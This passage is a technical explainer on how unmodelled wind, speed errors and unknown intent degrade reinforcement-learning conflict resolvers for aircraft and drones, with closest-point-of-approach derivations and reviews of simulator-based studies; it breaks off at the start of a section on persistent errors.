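# How wind, trajectory prediction error and unknown intent affect learned aircraft conflict resolution

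## How a learned resolver is trained and what its simulator leaves out

Air traffic control keeps aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. When two aircraft come closer than this, it is called a *loss of separation*. A *conflict* is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if the aircraft stay on their present courses. Conflict resolution means changing the course, speed or altitude of at least one of them in time to prevent the loss of separation. Human controllers do this today. Engineers have also written geometric algorithms for the task, and more recently researchers have turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator. A network trained this way to resolve conflicts is a *learned resolver*.

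The required distance depends on the type of aircraft. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, give about 5 nautical miles (NM) for crewed aircraft and 50 to 200 metres for drones. Much of the research on learned resolvers concerns drones. There is no official standard for them yet, but 50 metres is a common choice.

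Many learned resolvers train in simulators where every aircraft flies exactly as predicted. Real aircraft meet unforecast winds, fly a few knots faster or slower than expected, and turn for reasons unknown to nearby traffic. How much these errors matter depends partly on the geometry of the conflict.

### The closest point of approach

Take two aircraft at the same level. The resolver steers one of them, the *ownship*, and has to avoid the other, the *intruder*. Let r be the intruder's position minus the ownship's position, and v the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's velocity. If both aircraft hold their velocity, their relative position after a time t is r + vt, and the squared distance between them is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment at which they are nearest, the *closest point of approach* (CPA). With T for the time to CPA and d for the distance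 at that moment, the miss distance:

T = −(r·v) / |v|²

d = |r × v| / |v|

In two dimensions, r × v is a single number, equal to the east component of r times the north component of v, minus the north component of r times the east component of v. A negative T means the aircraft have already passed each other. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, write the time to CPA in this form. Rahman and colleagues subtract the velocities in the opposite order, so their version has no minus sign but gives the same result.

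Both formulas use *state-based prediction*, which extends an aircraft's path in a straight line from its present position and velocity. Rahman and colleagues count a pair as in conflict only if d is less than the required separation R and the time at which the intruder would first come within R, T − √(R² − d²)/|v|, falls within a chosen look-ahead time. The method doesn't use a flight plan, so it is useful when the future route is unknown, but it can miss conflicts caused by an aircraft's *intent*, meaning its planned turns, climbs or speed changes.

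For example, the ownship flies north at 450 knots, and an intruder 41 NM to the east and 49 NM to the north flies west at the same speed. The formulas give a time to CPA of six minutes and a miss distance of 5.7 NM. The miss distance is above the 5 NM minimum, so there is no conflict and a resolver does not need to act.

### From a velocity error to a change in miss distance

If an unpredicted change δ makes the relative velocity v + δ instead of v, a short derivation gives the effect on the miss distance.

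Let c be the relative position at the predicted CPA, so that c = r + Tv. Its length is d, and it is perpendicular to v, since otherwise the aircraft would still be getting closer or would already be moving apart. With the changed velocity, the relative position after the same time T is r + T(v + δ), which equals c + Tδ. The intruder is therefore displaced by Tδ from where the prediction put it. The part of that displacement parallel to v moves the intruder along its relative track and alters only the moment of passing. The part perpendicular to v lies along c and adds to the miss distance or subtracts from it. Hence:

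change in miss distance ≈ T × (component of δ perpendicular to v)

The result is approximate because δ also rotates the relative track slightly, which shifts the true CPA. The error is small when δ is small compared with v. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another on a nearly parallel course, v is small, so the full formulas are safer. The approximation also assumes the change starts immediately. If it starts after a delay of s, the multiplier is T − s.

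The effect of a speed error on miss distance depends on the size and direction of the resulting error in relative velocity. In the example, the relative velocity points south-west, at 45 degrees to the intruder's course. If the intruder flies at 430 knots instead of 450, about 14 of the missing 20 knots are perpendicular to the relative velocity, which amounts to 1.4 NM over six minutes. The intruder was due to cross ahead of the ownship, so being late brings it closer, to 4.2 NM. A speed error of less than 5 per cent is therefore enough to cause a loss of separation. If instead both aircraft fly 20 knots faster than predicted, the relative velocity keeps its direction, so the miss distance stays at 5.7 NM and they pass about 15 seconds sooner.

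A position error changes the miss distance by the error's component perpendicular to the relative velocity v, however far ahead the resolver looks, whereas the effect of a velocity error grows with the look-ahead time. Rahman and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random position errors, showing that the predicted CPA positions scatter along a single line perpendicular to v.

For drones, velocity error multiplied by the time to the closest point of approach soon uses up the separation margin. ADS-L, the system proposed for broadcasting drone positions in European airspace, has velocity accuracy classes of under 10, under 3 and under 1 metre per second. An unpredicted velocity of 1 metre per second across the relative track shifts the miss distance by 15 metres if the closest point of approach is 15 seconds away, which may be tolerable with a 50-metre separation minimum. At 300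 seconds, the shift is 300 metres. Ribeiro and colleagues used a 300-second look-ahead for their geometric baseline because it performed best in their simulation, but warned that it would likely do worse where positions and future paths are uncertain.

That baseline is the *Modified Voltage Potential* method (MVP), a geometric algorithm that involves no learning and that researchers often use for comparison. It applies the approximation above in reverse. MVP predicts where both aircraft will be at CPA, measures how far the miss distance falls short of the required separation, and divides that shortfall by the time to CPA to get a velocity change. The ownship adds this change to its current velocity in the direction that pushes the two predicted positions apart. Two aircraft that will pass at 3 NM in six minutes are 2 NM short of a 5 NM minimum, so the method calls for 20 knots at right angles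 to the relative track. In the version that Rahman and colleagues describe, a small correction enlarges the target so that the new course does not graze the edge of the intruder's protected zone. With several intruders, MVP adds up the separate velocity changes. If both aircraft use MVP, they move in opposite directions, so they cooperate without exchanging messages. But MVP takes T and d from straight-line prediction, so an error in v causes an error in its manoeuvre too.

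### The training loop

A learned resolver has no such formula built in. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes the general training procedure. At each step, the agent receives the state of its environment and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that links states to actions is the *policy*, here a neural network, and training adjusts it to maximize the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

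The resolver of Ribeiro and colleagues is a typical case. Every second it receives 19 numbers for each drone. Three describe the ownship: its heading, its speed and the bearing to its target. The other 16 describe the four nearest aircraft, with four numbers for each:

- current distance
- relative heading
- distance at CPA
- time to CPA

The network outputs a heading change of up to 15 degrees either way and a speed change of up to 5 metres per second. A second version also receives altitudes and controls vertical speed. The only reward term is −1 for every loss of separation that occurred anywhere in the simulated airspace during the last second. Eight of the 19 inputs, the distances and times at CPA, are predictions that hold only if both aircraft keep to a straight line at constant speed.

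In the 2022 work, training ran for 300 episodes of 20 minutes each. By the end, the resolver prevented a loss of separation in 99.7 per cent of conflicts when it controlled heading and speed, though MVP had fewer losses in total. With altitude control, the two were about equal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reported consistently fewer losses for their learned resolvers than for MVP.

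### Exact motion and predictable neighbours

The mathematics of reinforcement learning allows for uncertain outcomes. Razzaghi and colleagues define the transition function, which determines the next state, as a probability distribution, so the same state and action may lead to different outcomes. The function could easily include random wind or a late turn, so any exactness comes from how the simulator is built.

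In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues train agents to take drones up or down through layers of cruising traffic. The reward is +1 for reaching the target layer, −1 for a loss of separation and 0 otherwise. The simulator's dynamics fully determine the transition function. Every 1.5 seconds the agent picks an action, and the simulator applies it within the limits of the aircraft's performance. The cruising aircraft continue at a constant 10 metres per second and never take avoiding action. The next observation comes from the simulator's own record of where every aircraft is.

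In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, every aircraft follows the same policy, so the neighbours also change course. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that each aircraft faces an environment that shifts as training goes on. But the neighbours' course changes still come from one policy, and the network trains alongside it for hundreds of episodes. Intent can be known in this sense without anyone transmitting a flight plan, as long as the other aircraft behave regularly.

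In an exact simulator, while no aircraft manoeuvres, T falls by one second every second and the predicted miss distance d stays constant, so aircraft predicted to pass 51 metres apart will pass 51 metres apart. If the minimum separation is 50 metres and the reward penalises only actual losses of separation, passing at 51 metres earns the same reward as passing at 500, so training does not directly reward the network for leaving a margin.

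With some error in the velocities, two choices of equal value in the exact simulator can carry very different risks of a loss of separation. Suppose CPA is 15 seconds away and the velocity error across the relative track is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The miss distance then has a standard deviation of 15 metres. If nobody corrects the course, a planned pass at 51 metres ends in a loss of separation about 47 per cent of the time, and one at 80 metres about 2 per cent of the time.

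A *step-by-step resolver*, which chooses a new action every few seconds, can correct part of the error as it appears. With 5 seconds left to CPA, the same velocity error displaces the intruder by only 5 metres, but a 10-metre correction requires a velocity change of 2 metres per second, compared with 0.7 metres per second when 15 seconds are left. A *one-shot resolver*, which issues one complete manoeuvre and does not revise it, cannot make the correction at all.

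Some evidence suggests that networks learn to rely on the exact prediction. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues mapped their trained agents' actions against the time and distance at CPA. The agent that controlled only vertical speed changed its behaviour abruptly at a predicted distance of 50 metres. Such a sharp threshold is harmless in the exact simulator. But with the prediction error from the last example, an aircraft that will actually pass at 51 metres would be predicted to pass closer than 50 metres almost half the time.

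Other learned resolvers may not have this weakness. The inputs included a yes-or-no flag for conflict, which supplied a ready-made threshold, and an agent limited to vertical speed cannot change the horizontal miss distance. Agents that could also change speed or heading did not show the sharp edge, and they acted on aircraft that were not yet in conflict. Similarly, the resolver trained by Ribeiro and colleagues responded more to the current distance of its neighbours than to the predicted distance at CPA. These behaviours might give some protection against prediction error, even though the training did not require it. Measuring how much would require flying the same policies with and without the error.

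### What BlueSky and BlueSky-Gym include

Both of these studies use BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. It runs much faster than real time, which matters when a network needs millions of training steps, and groups outside Delft use it too. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025), a study of air taxi routes over South Austin, uses BlueSky in the usual way. The simulator supplies the state of every aircraft at each time step, and the learning program sends back altitude commands.

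Until recently, each group had to write its own traffic scenarios and its own code to connect BlueSky to the learning software, so results were hard to compare. In 2024, Groot, Leto and colleagues presented *BlueSky-Gym*, a common set of environments, with seven in the first release. It follows Gymnasium, the usual Python interface for reinforcement learning, in which a program passes an action to a function called `step` and receives the next observation and the reward.

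| Environment | Agent controls | Numbers in the observation | What the agent must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DescentEnv | vertical speed | 4 | nothing |
| VerticalCREnv | vertical speed | 4, plus 7 per aircraft | cruising aircraft on conflicting paths |
| PlanWaypointEnv | heading | 4 per waypoint | nothing |
| HorizontalCREnv | heading | 3, plus 5 per aircraft | aircraft that start on conflicting paths |
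| SectorCREnv | heading and speed | 3, plus 7 per aircraft | dense traffic with random starting states |
| StaticObstacleEnv | heading and speed | 3, plus 4 per obstacle | fixed obstacles |
| MergeEnv | heading and speed | 5, plus 7 per aircraft | aircraft bound for the same runway |

Groot, Leto and colleagues do not mention wind, sensor noise or prediction error for any of the seven environments. They note that the algorithm can learn the predefined control logic that the other aircraft follow. The package's PyPI page, *BlueSky-Gym*, gives training instructions but does not mention wind or uncertainty either. Documentation is weaker evidence than source code, and a later version may differ, but anyone who trains on these environments as described should assume that the simulated motion is exact.

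The environments randomise the starting situation of each episode so that the network cannot memorise a sequence of actions. This varies where the aircraft begin but not how they fly afterwards, so a resolver can train on a million different encounters without any in which the prediction was wrong.

A more detailed simulator does not in itself prepare a resolver for error, because a detailed aircraft model can be just as exact as a simple one. The resolver practises with error only if someone adds it to the simulation. Moving between simulators is evidently not trivial, however. In *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025) trained resolvers first in a simple simulator and then in a detailed one. One algorithm did 60 per cent of its training in the simple simulator and earned a 24 per cent higher reward in the detailed one than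 when it trained only there. A second algorithm gained 37 per cent with 40 per cent of its training in the simple simulator. The on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience gathered with their current policy, gained almost nothing or did worse.

BlueSky can simulate turbulence and wind that varies in space and time, according to Hoekstra's (2025) presentation of the simulator. Its command list has a switch for turbulence and noise. But Rahman and colleagues had to extend the simulator to test navigation errors. A few groups have built uncertainty into the learning problem. Vlaskin and colleagues trained one of their two resolvers with random errors in the observed positions, and Badea, Groot and colleagues also worked with uncertain traffic in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*.

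In BlueSky, the user has to define the wind. According to the simulator's documentation, BlueSky's *windsim* (2019), the user enters a direction and speed for a given latitude, longitude and altitude, and can repeat this for other points and heights. This wind is the same in every episode unless the training program draws new values each time.

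## When wind changes the distance between two aircraft

A pilot or autopilot controls an aircraft's *heading*, the direction its nose points, and its *airspeed*, its speed through the air. Wind moves the air, so the aircraft's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the wind velocity. The direction of its path over the ground, the *ground track*, may therefore differ from its heading, and its speed over the ground, the *ground speed*, may differ from its airspeed.

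The effect on separation depends on whether both aircraft meet the same wind and on what each autopilot holds constant.

### Uniform wind and constant headings

The simplest wind is steady and uniform, with one speed and direction everywhere. Let the two aircraft have velocities a₁ and a₂ through the air, and let w be the wind. The relative velocity is then

v = (a₂ + w) − (a₁ + w) = a₂ − a₁

The wind moves both aircraft equally, so it doesn't change the time to CPA or the miss distance, however strong it is. It only changes where they pass each other.

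This holds only if both aircraft keep their heading and airspeed, as they do when a controller has assigned each a heading. On a flight-plan route, the autopilot normally follows a line over the ground. It turns the nose into the wind to stay on that line, so the wind's effects on the two aircraft no longer cancel out.

### Two aircraft that hold their ground tracks

Two aircraft fly at 450 knots on tracks that cross at 90 degrees. The northbound aircraft starts 60 NM from the crossing point, and the eastbound one starts 69.9 NM away. Without wind, they pass 7 NM apart after 8.7 minutes.

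Now add a 60-knot wind towards the east that nobody has modelled. The eastbound aircraft gains all of it and flies at 510 knots over the ground. The northbound aircraft has to point 7.7 degrees to the left to stay on its track, which leaves it a ground speed of √(450² − 60²), or about 446 knots. The relative velocity is now 510 knots east and 446 knots south, and the miss distance is

d = |69.9 × 446 − 60 × 510| / √(510² + 446²) ≈ 0.85 NM

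The same calculation for other winds gives the following results.

| Unmodelled wind | What both aircraft hold | Ground speed, northbound / eastbound (knots) | Miss distance (NM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | heading or track | 450 / 450 | 7.0 |
| 60 knots towards the east | heading and airspeed | 454 / 510 | 7.0 |
| 10 knots towards the east | track and airspeed | 450 / 460 | 6.0 |
| 20 knots towards the east | track and airspeed | 450 / 470 | 4.96 |
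| 40 knots towards the east | track and airspeed | 448 / 490 | 2.9 |
| 60 knots towards the east | track and airspeed | 446 / 510 | 0.85 |
| 60 knots towards the west | track and airspeed | 446 / 390 | 13.1 |
| 60 knots towards the north-east | track and airspeed | 490 / 490 | 7.0 |

A 20-knot wind is enough to bring the two aircraft closer than the 5 NM minimum. A 60-knot wind can reduce the distance between them to almost zero, nearly double it or leave it unchanged, depending on the wind's direction.

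In a frame of reference that moves with the air, there is no wind, and the eastbound aircraft flies exactly as planned. The northbound aircraft, however, has turned 7.7 degrees towards it to correct for the wind. This turn brings the aircraft closer together, just as an avoiding turn in the wrong direction would.

When the wind is weak compared with the airspeed, an aircraft that holds its track gains or loses ground speed roughly equal to the wind component along the track, and its heading correction cancels the component across it. The relative velocity of two such aircraft therefore changes by about the wind speed times the sine of the angle between their tracks. This change is largest when the tracks cross at right angles and zero when the aircraft fly in the same or exactly opposite directions. Only the part of the change perpendicular to the relative velocity alters the miss distance.

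When two aircraft converge from opposite directions on straight, level tracks in a uniform wind, an error in the wind forecast moves their meeting place but doesn't change their closing speed, because one aircraft gains the groundspeed that the other loses. *Wind Prediction Accuracy for Air Traffic Management Decision Support Tools* (Cole, Green and colleagues, 2000) nevertheless calls this the worst case, because a wind error puts one aircraft ahead of its predicted position and the other behind. That description makes more sense when one of the aircraft is due to turn or change level at a fixed point on its route.

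State-based prediction can account for the present wind without separate wind data if it starts from ground velocity, which already includes the wind's effect. Once the eastbound aircraft is moving at 510 knots, a step-by-step resolver that receives ground velocities will calculate the 0.85 NM miss distance with about eight minutes left to act. A planner that calculated both flights from airspeed and a calm forecast will still predict 7 NM. State-based prediction fails when the wind changes further along the route.

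### Wind that varies from place to place, and gusts

Two aircraft some distance apart rarely fly in the same wind. If the winds are w₁ and w₂, the relative velocity changes by w₂ − w₁ even when both aircraft hold their headings. A 10-knot difference across the relative track shifts the miss distance by 1.4 NM over the 8.7 minutes of the crossing example.

Gusts are brief departures from the average wind. A 10-knot gust that lasts 10 seconds carries a freely drifting aircraft about 51 metres. This is roughly half a per cent of the required separation en route, but all of it for drones with a 50-metre minimum. Successive gusts partly cancel. If they are independent, the typical displacement grows with the square root of time, whereas displacement from a steady wind error grows in proportion to time.

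Whether gusts and other random winds change the distance between two aircraft depends on how similar they are at the two positions. Hu and Prandini, in *Aircraft Conflict Detection* (2003), put this into an equation. Earlier methods had mostly treated the two position errors as independent. Hu and Prandini objected that wind is the main source of the uncertainty, and that it acts more alike on two aircraft the closer they get. In their model, the actual velocity of each aircraft is its planned velocity plus a known wind plus a random part, which covers turbulence and errors in the wind measurement. If the known wind is uniform, it drops out when one equation is subtracted from the other, leaving

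dY = v dt + σ √(2(1 − h(|Y|))) dW

Here Y is the relative position, v the planned relative velocity, σ the strength of the random wind and W a standard random walk in continuous time. The function h is the correlation between the random winds at the two aircraft. It equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the aircraft move apart. When h is 1, the random term disappears and the aircraft fly their planned relative course. When h is 0, the random part of the relative motion has twice the variance of the random part of one aircraft's motion.

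Hu and Prandini let h fall exponentially with distance, quickly in one case and a hundred times more slowly in the other. Near the edge of the protected zone, the random relative motion in the slow case is less than a fifth of that in the fast case. The maps of conflict probability differ clearly in shape and extent. They are contour plots for an encounter without physical units, so they give no percentage that would apply to real traffic.

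Glover and Lygeros (2004), in *A Stochastic Hybrid Model for Air Traffic Control Simulation*, put numbers on the effect with more realistic aircraft. They describe the importance of wind correlation as a matter of dispute at the time, with heuristic arguments on both sides. Their simulator drew its wind statistics from American weather data, and its autopilots steered back to the planned track while holding airspeed. They simulated a pair of aircraft on a simple flight plan many times and compared the positions after 20 minutes:

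| Wind at the two aircraft | Standard deviation of separation | Standard deviation of average position |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 5,000 m | 5,250 m |
| Correlated | 305 m | 7,120 m |

A shared wind carries both aircraft the same way, so wind correlation made their separation about 16 times less variable and the location of the encounter more variable. According to Glover and Lygeros, correlation makes a conflict less likely for pairs that are not on course for one and more likely for pairs that are. A detection tool that ignores correlation will therefore raise unnecessary alerts.

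They add that the reduction depends on the routes. In the crossing example, the miss distance fell by more than 6 NM even though the wind was perfectly correlated. Shared wind cancels when aircraft hold their headings or parallel tracks, but not when they hold crossing tracks. Later methods, such as the one in *A probabilistic approach to mid-term conflict*, calculate the mean and covariance of the relative position directly from the correlated wind field, which can account for both effects.

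A training simulator that gives each aircraft independent random wind therefore models weather poorly. It makes nearby aircraft drift apart or together too readily, and it omits the shared error that matters on crossing tracks.

### How large wind forecast errors are

Planners correct for the wind they expect, so prediction error comes from the difference between the forecast and the actual wind. A correctly forecast jet stream of 100 knots causes no prediction error, but an unexpected wind of 20 knots does. Lee, Weygandt and colleagues at NASA and the American weather agency NOAA observed that typical trajectory predictors use the forecast but do not account for its uncertainty. They estimated that uncertainty from the spread among forecasts issued at different hours.

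Cole and colleagues compared over a million wind reports from airliners with the Rapid Update Cycle, the American short-range forecast of the time. The reports covered about a year from August 1996, in a region 1,300 km across centred on Denver. The root-mean-square error of the wind vector was 5.26 metres per second (about 10 knots) for the original version of the forecast and 4.67 for its successor. An unforecast wind of 10 knots shifts the miss distance in the crossing example by up to about 1.4 NM, with the largest shift when it blows towards the south-east or north-west.

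These averages don't show the occasional large errors. Cole and colleagues treated 10 metres per second, about 20 knots, as the point where wind error becomes a problem for automated tools. They noted that a 15-knot headwind error lasting 20 minutes puts an aircraft 5 NM from its predicted position. With the original model, 8 per cent of the reports differed from the forecast by more than 10 metres per second. The newer model reduced this to 3 per cent, partly because its forecasts arrived sooner and covered times less far ahead. In a separate comparison, adding recent aircraft reports to the original forecast reduced the share from 11 to 4 per cent.

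Large wind errors do harm mainly when they persist along a route, because an aircraft soon passes an error at a single point. Out of 7,023 hours, Cole and colleagues found 46 in which more than half the reports were off by over 10 metres per second. Adding recent aircraft reports left only one such hour. On one test flight in 1994, the cruise wind error was around 60 knots on repeated runs, which they attributed to a misplaced weather front in the forecast. The 60 knots in the crossing example is therefore extreme, but it has happened. An error on that scale is likely to affect both aircraft of a pair, so it acts much like the uniform wind in the example.

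Forecasts have improved since the 1990s, but airlines don't always use the most detailed one. Edwards, Glina and colleagues (2017) report in *Wind Information Requirements for NextGen Operations* that eight of nine large American carriers planned flights with the Global Forecast System, which had a half-degree grid and updated every six hours. None used the High Resolution Rapid Refresh, which had a 3 km grid and updated hourly. Half a degree of latitude is 30 NM, so two aircraft about to lose separation will usually be in the same grid cell, and the coarser forecast provides very little information about the difference between their winds.

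More recent improvements in wind forecasts come from aircraft data. *EMADDC* (de Haan, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts the data airliners send to air traffic control radars into wind and temperature observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used such data from around the world since 8 May 2025. In trials, this raised the number of aircraft wind observations it used each day from 691,000 to 1,695,000, and its 12-hour wind forecasts matched other aircraft reports up to about 8 per cent better in the tropics. The effect was largely neutral over Europe, where it already had such data. These gains reduce the typical error, but they don't measure how often a forecast still puts a front in the wrong place.

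### Wind error varied alone, with a resolver that does not learn

*Estimation of Separation Buffers for Wind-Prediction Error in an Airborne Separation Assistance* (Consiglio, Hoadley and Allen, 2009), an older NASA study, tested how unforecast wind affects a whole conflict resolution system by simulating aircraft that resolved conflicts from the cockpit. The software, which did not use a neural network, shared flight plans between aircraft, looked 10 minutes ahead and searched for a new route with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection.

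The aircraft flew in all directions across a circular area 160 NM wide, all at the same altitude. Their software assumed no wind, while the simulator applied a uniform wind of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 knots. The flight management system kept the aircraft on their planned ground tracks, so the wind's effects on two aircraft did not cancel out. Traffic density ranged from about 5 to 21 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. Consiglio and colleagues deliberately added no safety margin to the 5 NM minimum separation.

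Losses of separation became more frequent as either wind error or traffic density increased, and reached nearly one per flight hour under the most extreme conditions. In many of these losses, the aircraft were less than 0.05 NM short of the required separation, and at the highest density the traffic alone was too complex for the algorithm. The number of conflicts the software detected barely changed with the wind, but late detections and secondary conflicts (new conflicts created by resolving the first) seemed to increase with wind error.

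To estimate the necessary margin, Consiglio and colleagues fitted a curve to the closest approach in each condition. At 16 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, their equation gives a closest approach of about 4.4 NM without wind error and 2.1 NM with a 40-knot error. They concluded that increasing the separation from 5 NM to 8 NM would be enough at eight times the traffic density of the time, and that no extra margin was needed at the density of the time. The second conclusion is an extrapolation, because the lightest traffic they simulated was 3.5 times as dense as that.

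The estimates are probably conservative for this system, because the experiment disabled the short-range backup that would normally activate during the last few minutes. A smaller set of runs reversed the error by including wind in the forecast but not in the air. The closest approaches differed from those in the main runs, so the effect of a wind error may depend on more than its size. Consiglio and colleagues had only one sample of these runs and did not determine the cause.

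### The learned resolver of Badea and colleagues

Badea and colleagues (2022) tested a learned resolver in wind, but only in combination with another error. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards the network for keeping some randomness in its choices to help it explore. A single network controlled all 10 aircraft in an episode. Every 5 seconds, it could turn each aircraft by up to 22.5 degrees and change its speed by up to about 33 knots, a third of the range between 400 and 500 knots.

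The aircraft carried out these commands instantly, without limits on turning or acceleration. Badea and colleagues chose this unrealistic behaviour to find the best performance the method could achieve. The network received no information about the wind. Its inputs for each aircraft were that aircraft's airspeed, preferred speed and bearing to its target, the distances and relative headings of the two nearest aircraft, and the expected distance to each of those two at a future step.

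All aircraft shared one reward, the sum of their individual rewards. A loss of separation, defined as less than 5 NM between aircraft, subtracted 10 points, and straying from the direct course or the preferred speed subtracted much less. An episode ended when every aircraft had reached its target, or after 300 steps.

The experiment added three disturbances:

- *Position error:* at each step, the observed position of a neighbouring aircraft could be off by up to 500 metres in any direction.
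- *Wind:* each episode had one uniform wind with a random direction and a speed between 0 and 30 metres per second, or up to 58 knots.
- *Action delay:* a command could take effect up to 3 seconds late.

The results are averages over 100 episodes at the end of training.

| Condition | Losses of separation per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.52 | 248.07 |
| Wind and position error, 50% probability | 0.48 | 248.85 |
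| Wind and position error, 100% probability | 0.79 | 250.76 |
| Action delay, 50% probability | 0.78 | 248.39 |
| Action delay, 100% probability | 0.83 | 243.86 |

No row contains wind without position error, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In Badea and colleagues' definitions of the disturbances, the 50 or 100 per cent probability applies to position error at each step, while the wind is set once per episode. If every episode in both rows had wind, the increase from 0.48 to 0.79 reflects more frequent position error, or chance, and does not measure the effect of wind.

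The wind may also have been a mild test. Between two commands, uniform wind doesn't change the distance between aircraft that hold their headings, because it moves them all equally. It could still affect separation because the network keeps turning each aircraft back towards a fixed target, which resembles holding a ground track, but the network could also respond to the changed positions every 5 seconds. The description of the simulator does not specify whether a commanded direction is a heading or a ground track, and the effect of wind on separation depends on which it is.

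Badea and colleagues had expected every disturbance to increase the losses, so the 0.48 surprised them. They suggest that a 50 per cent probability may be too low to matter. Alternatively, position error may make neighbours look closer than they are, so that the network acts earlier. It could also help in head-on encounters, where each aircraft has to choose a side, because the choice is easier if the other aircraft appears slightly off to one side.

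These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and those that would explain a real benefit involve only position error. The difference is four losses in 100 episodes, which may be due to chance alone.

The delay results are easier to explain. The network chooses each command as if it will take effect at once, but a delay leaves less time for the same avoiding turn. When every command was delayed, aircraft also spent longer on the direct course to their targets. They arrived sooner on average but had more losses of separation.

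Badea and colleagues trained a separate network for each row of the table, in that row's condition. The figures therefore show how well a network can adapt to a disturbance present throughout training, but not how a network trained in calm, exact conditions performs when it first encounters wind. Measuring that would require testing the 0.52 network in the other conditions without retraining it.

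Between 0.48 and 0.83 losses of separation per episode of about 20 minutes only weakly support the abstract's description of the policy as robust and able to "maintain safe separation even in the presence of uncertainty", even though most losses in the undisturbed case were shallow, with the aircraft still 4 to 5 NM apart. The network also performed badly in denser traffic than it had trained on. When Badea and colleagues doubled the number of aircraft to 20, losses rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode. Letting the network also change altitude did not help with 10 aircraft, where losses were 0.88 per episode. A network trained with altitude control and 20 aircraft had 1.48 losses per episode.

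### Wind in studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied wind alone for a learned resolver. Recent work has paid more attention to errors in the resolver's observations, including the position noise that Vlaskin and colleagues used. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains drones to choose speeds from corrupted observations but bases the reward on their true positions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) handles the same kind of error during flight, with mechanisms that can supplement or replace robust training.

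A resolver that is robust to false positions may not be robust to wind. A corrupted satellite signal gives the resolver the wrong current positions without moving the aircraft. Wind can make its predictions of where the aircraft will go next wrong even when the current positions are accurate.

Research on flying a single aircraft has modelled wind in more detail. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a network to follow a path in a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second from a random direction. It adds noise to every sensor and gusts from the Dryden model, a standard mathematical description of turbulence. A conflict resolution study could use the same wind model, but would also have to specify how similar the gusts at neighbouring aircraft should be.

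## Speed and position errors that grow with time

Wind is not the only reason an aircraft may not be where it was predicted to be. The crew may choose a different cruise speed from the one in the flight plan, a heavily loaded aircraft may climb more slowly than expected, or a pilot may start a turn half a minute late. Like wind, these cause *trajectory prediction error*, the difference between an aircraft's predicted and actual positions. The harm an error does depends largely on how long it lasts and whether the resolver can act again.

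### Along-track, cross-track and vertical error

Prediction error has three components, each relative to the aircraft's planned path. *Along-track error* is how far the aircraft is ahead of or behind its predicted position. *Cross-track error* is how far it is to the left or right of the path, and *vertical error* is how far it is above or below the path.

In cruise, the along-track error usually grows fastest. The flight management system steers the aircraft back when it drifts sideways, which limits the cross-track error. But it normally holds a set airspeed or Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), so an aircraft that is slower than predicted keeps falling further behind its predicted position. Vertical error is small while an aircraft holds its level, but it can grow quickly in a climb or descent. An aircraft that climbs 200 feet per minute more slowly than predicted is 1,000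 feet below its predicted altitude after five minutes, which equals the usual vertical separation minimum.

Sui, Zhou and Cui (2024), in *Priority-based intelligent resolution method of multi-aircraft flight conflicts*, describe the two horizontal components with normal distributions. The cross-track standard deviation is constant, and the along-track standard deviation increases linearly:

σ_AT = σ_AT0 + αt

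Here t is the look-ahead time, σ_AT0 is the standard deviation at the start, and α is the growth rate in nautical miles (NM) per minute. If α is 0.25, the standard deviation grows by 3 NM in 12 minutes. A constant speed error with a standard deviation of 15 knots would produce the same growth.

Sensor noise is the difference between an aircraft's measured state and its true state at the present moment. Prediction error would exist even without sensor noise, because nobody knows exactly how fast the aircraft will fly over the next few minutes. Noise in the measured velocity also causes prediction error, because state-based prediction extrapolates from that velocity.

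As with wind, only the part of a displacement perpendicular to the relative velocity changes the miss distance. If two aircraft fly at equal speeds and their tracks differ by an angle φ, the relative velocity makes an angle of 90° − φ/2 with the intruder's track. Hence, for errors that are small compared with the distances involved:

change in miss distance ≈ cos(φ/2) × along-track error

change in miss distance ≈ sin(φ/2) × cross-track error

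When the tracks cross at right angles, an along-track or cross-track error changes the miss distance by 71 per cent of its size. At 30 degrees, the figure is 97 per cent for an along-track error but only 26 per cent for a cross-track error. For aircraft flying in opposite directions, an along-track error changes only the time at which they pass. Speed errors are therefore most harmful when tracks converge at a shallow angle. Such aircraft also close on each other slowly, which gives the error more time to build up.

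### Persistent errors and redrawn errors

If an intruder flies 10 knots faster than predicted for 8 minutes, it ends up 10 × 8/60 = 1.33 NM ahead of its predicted position.

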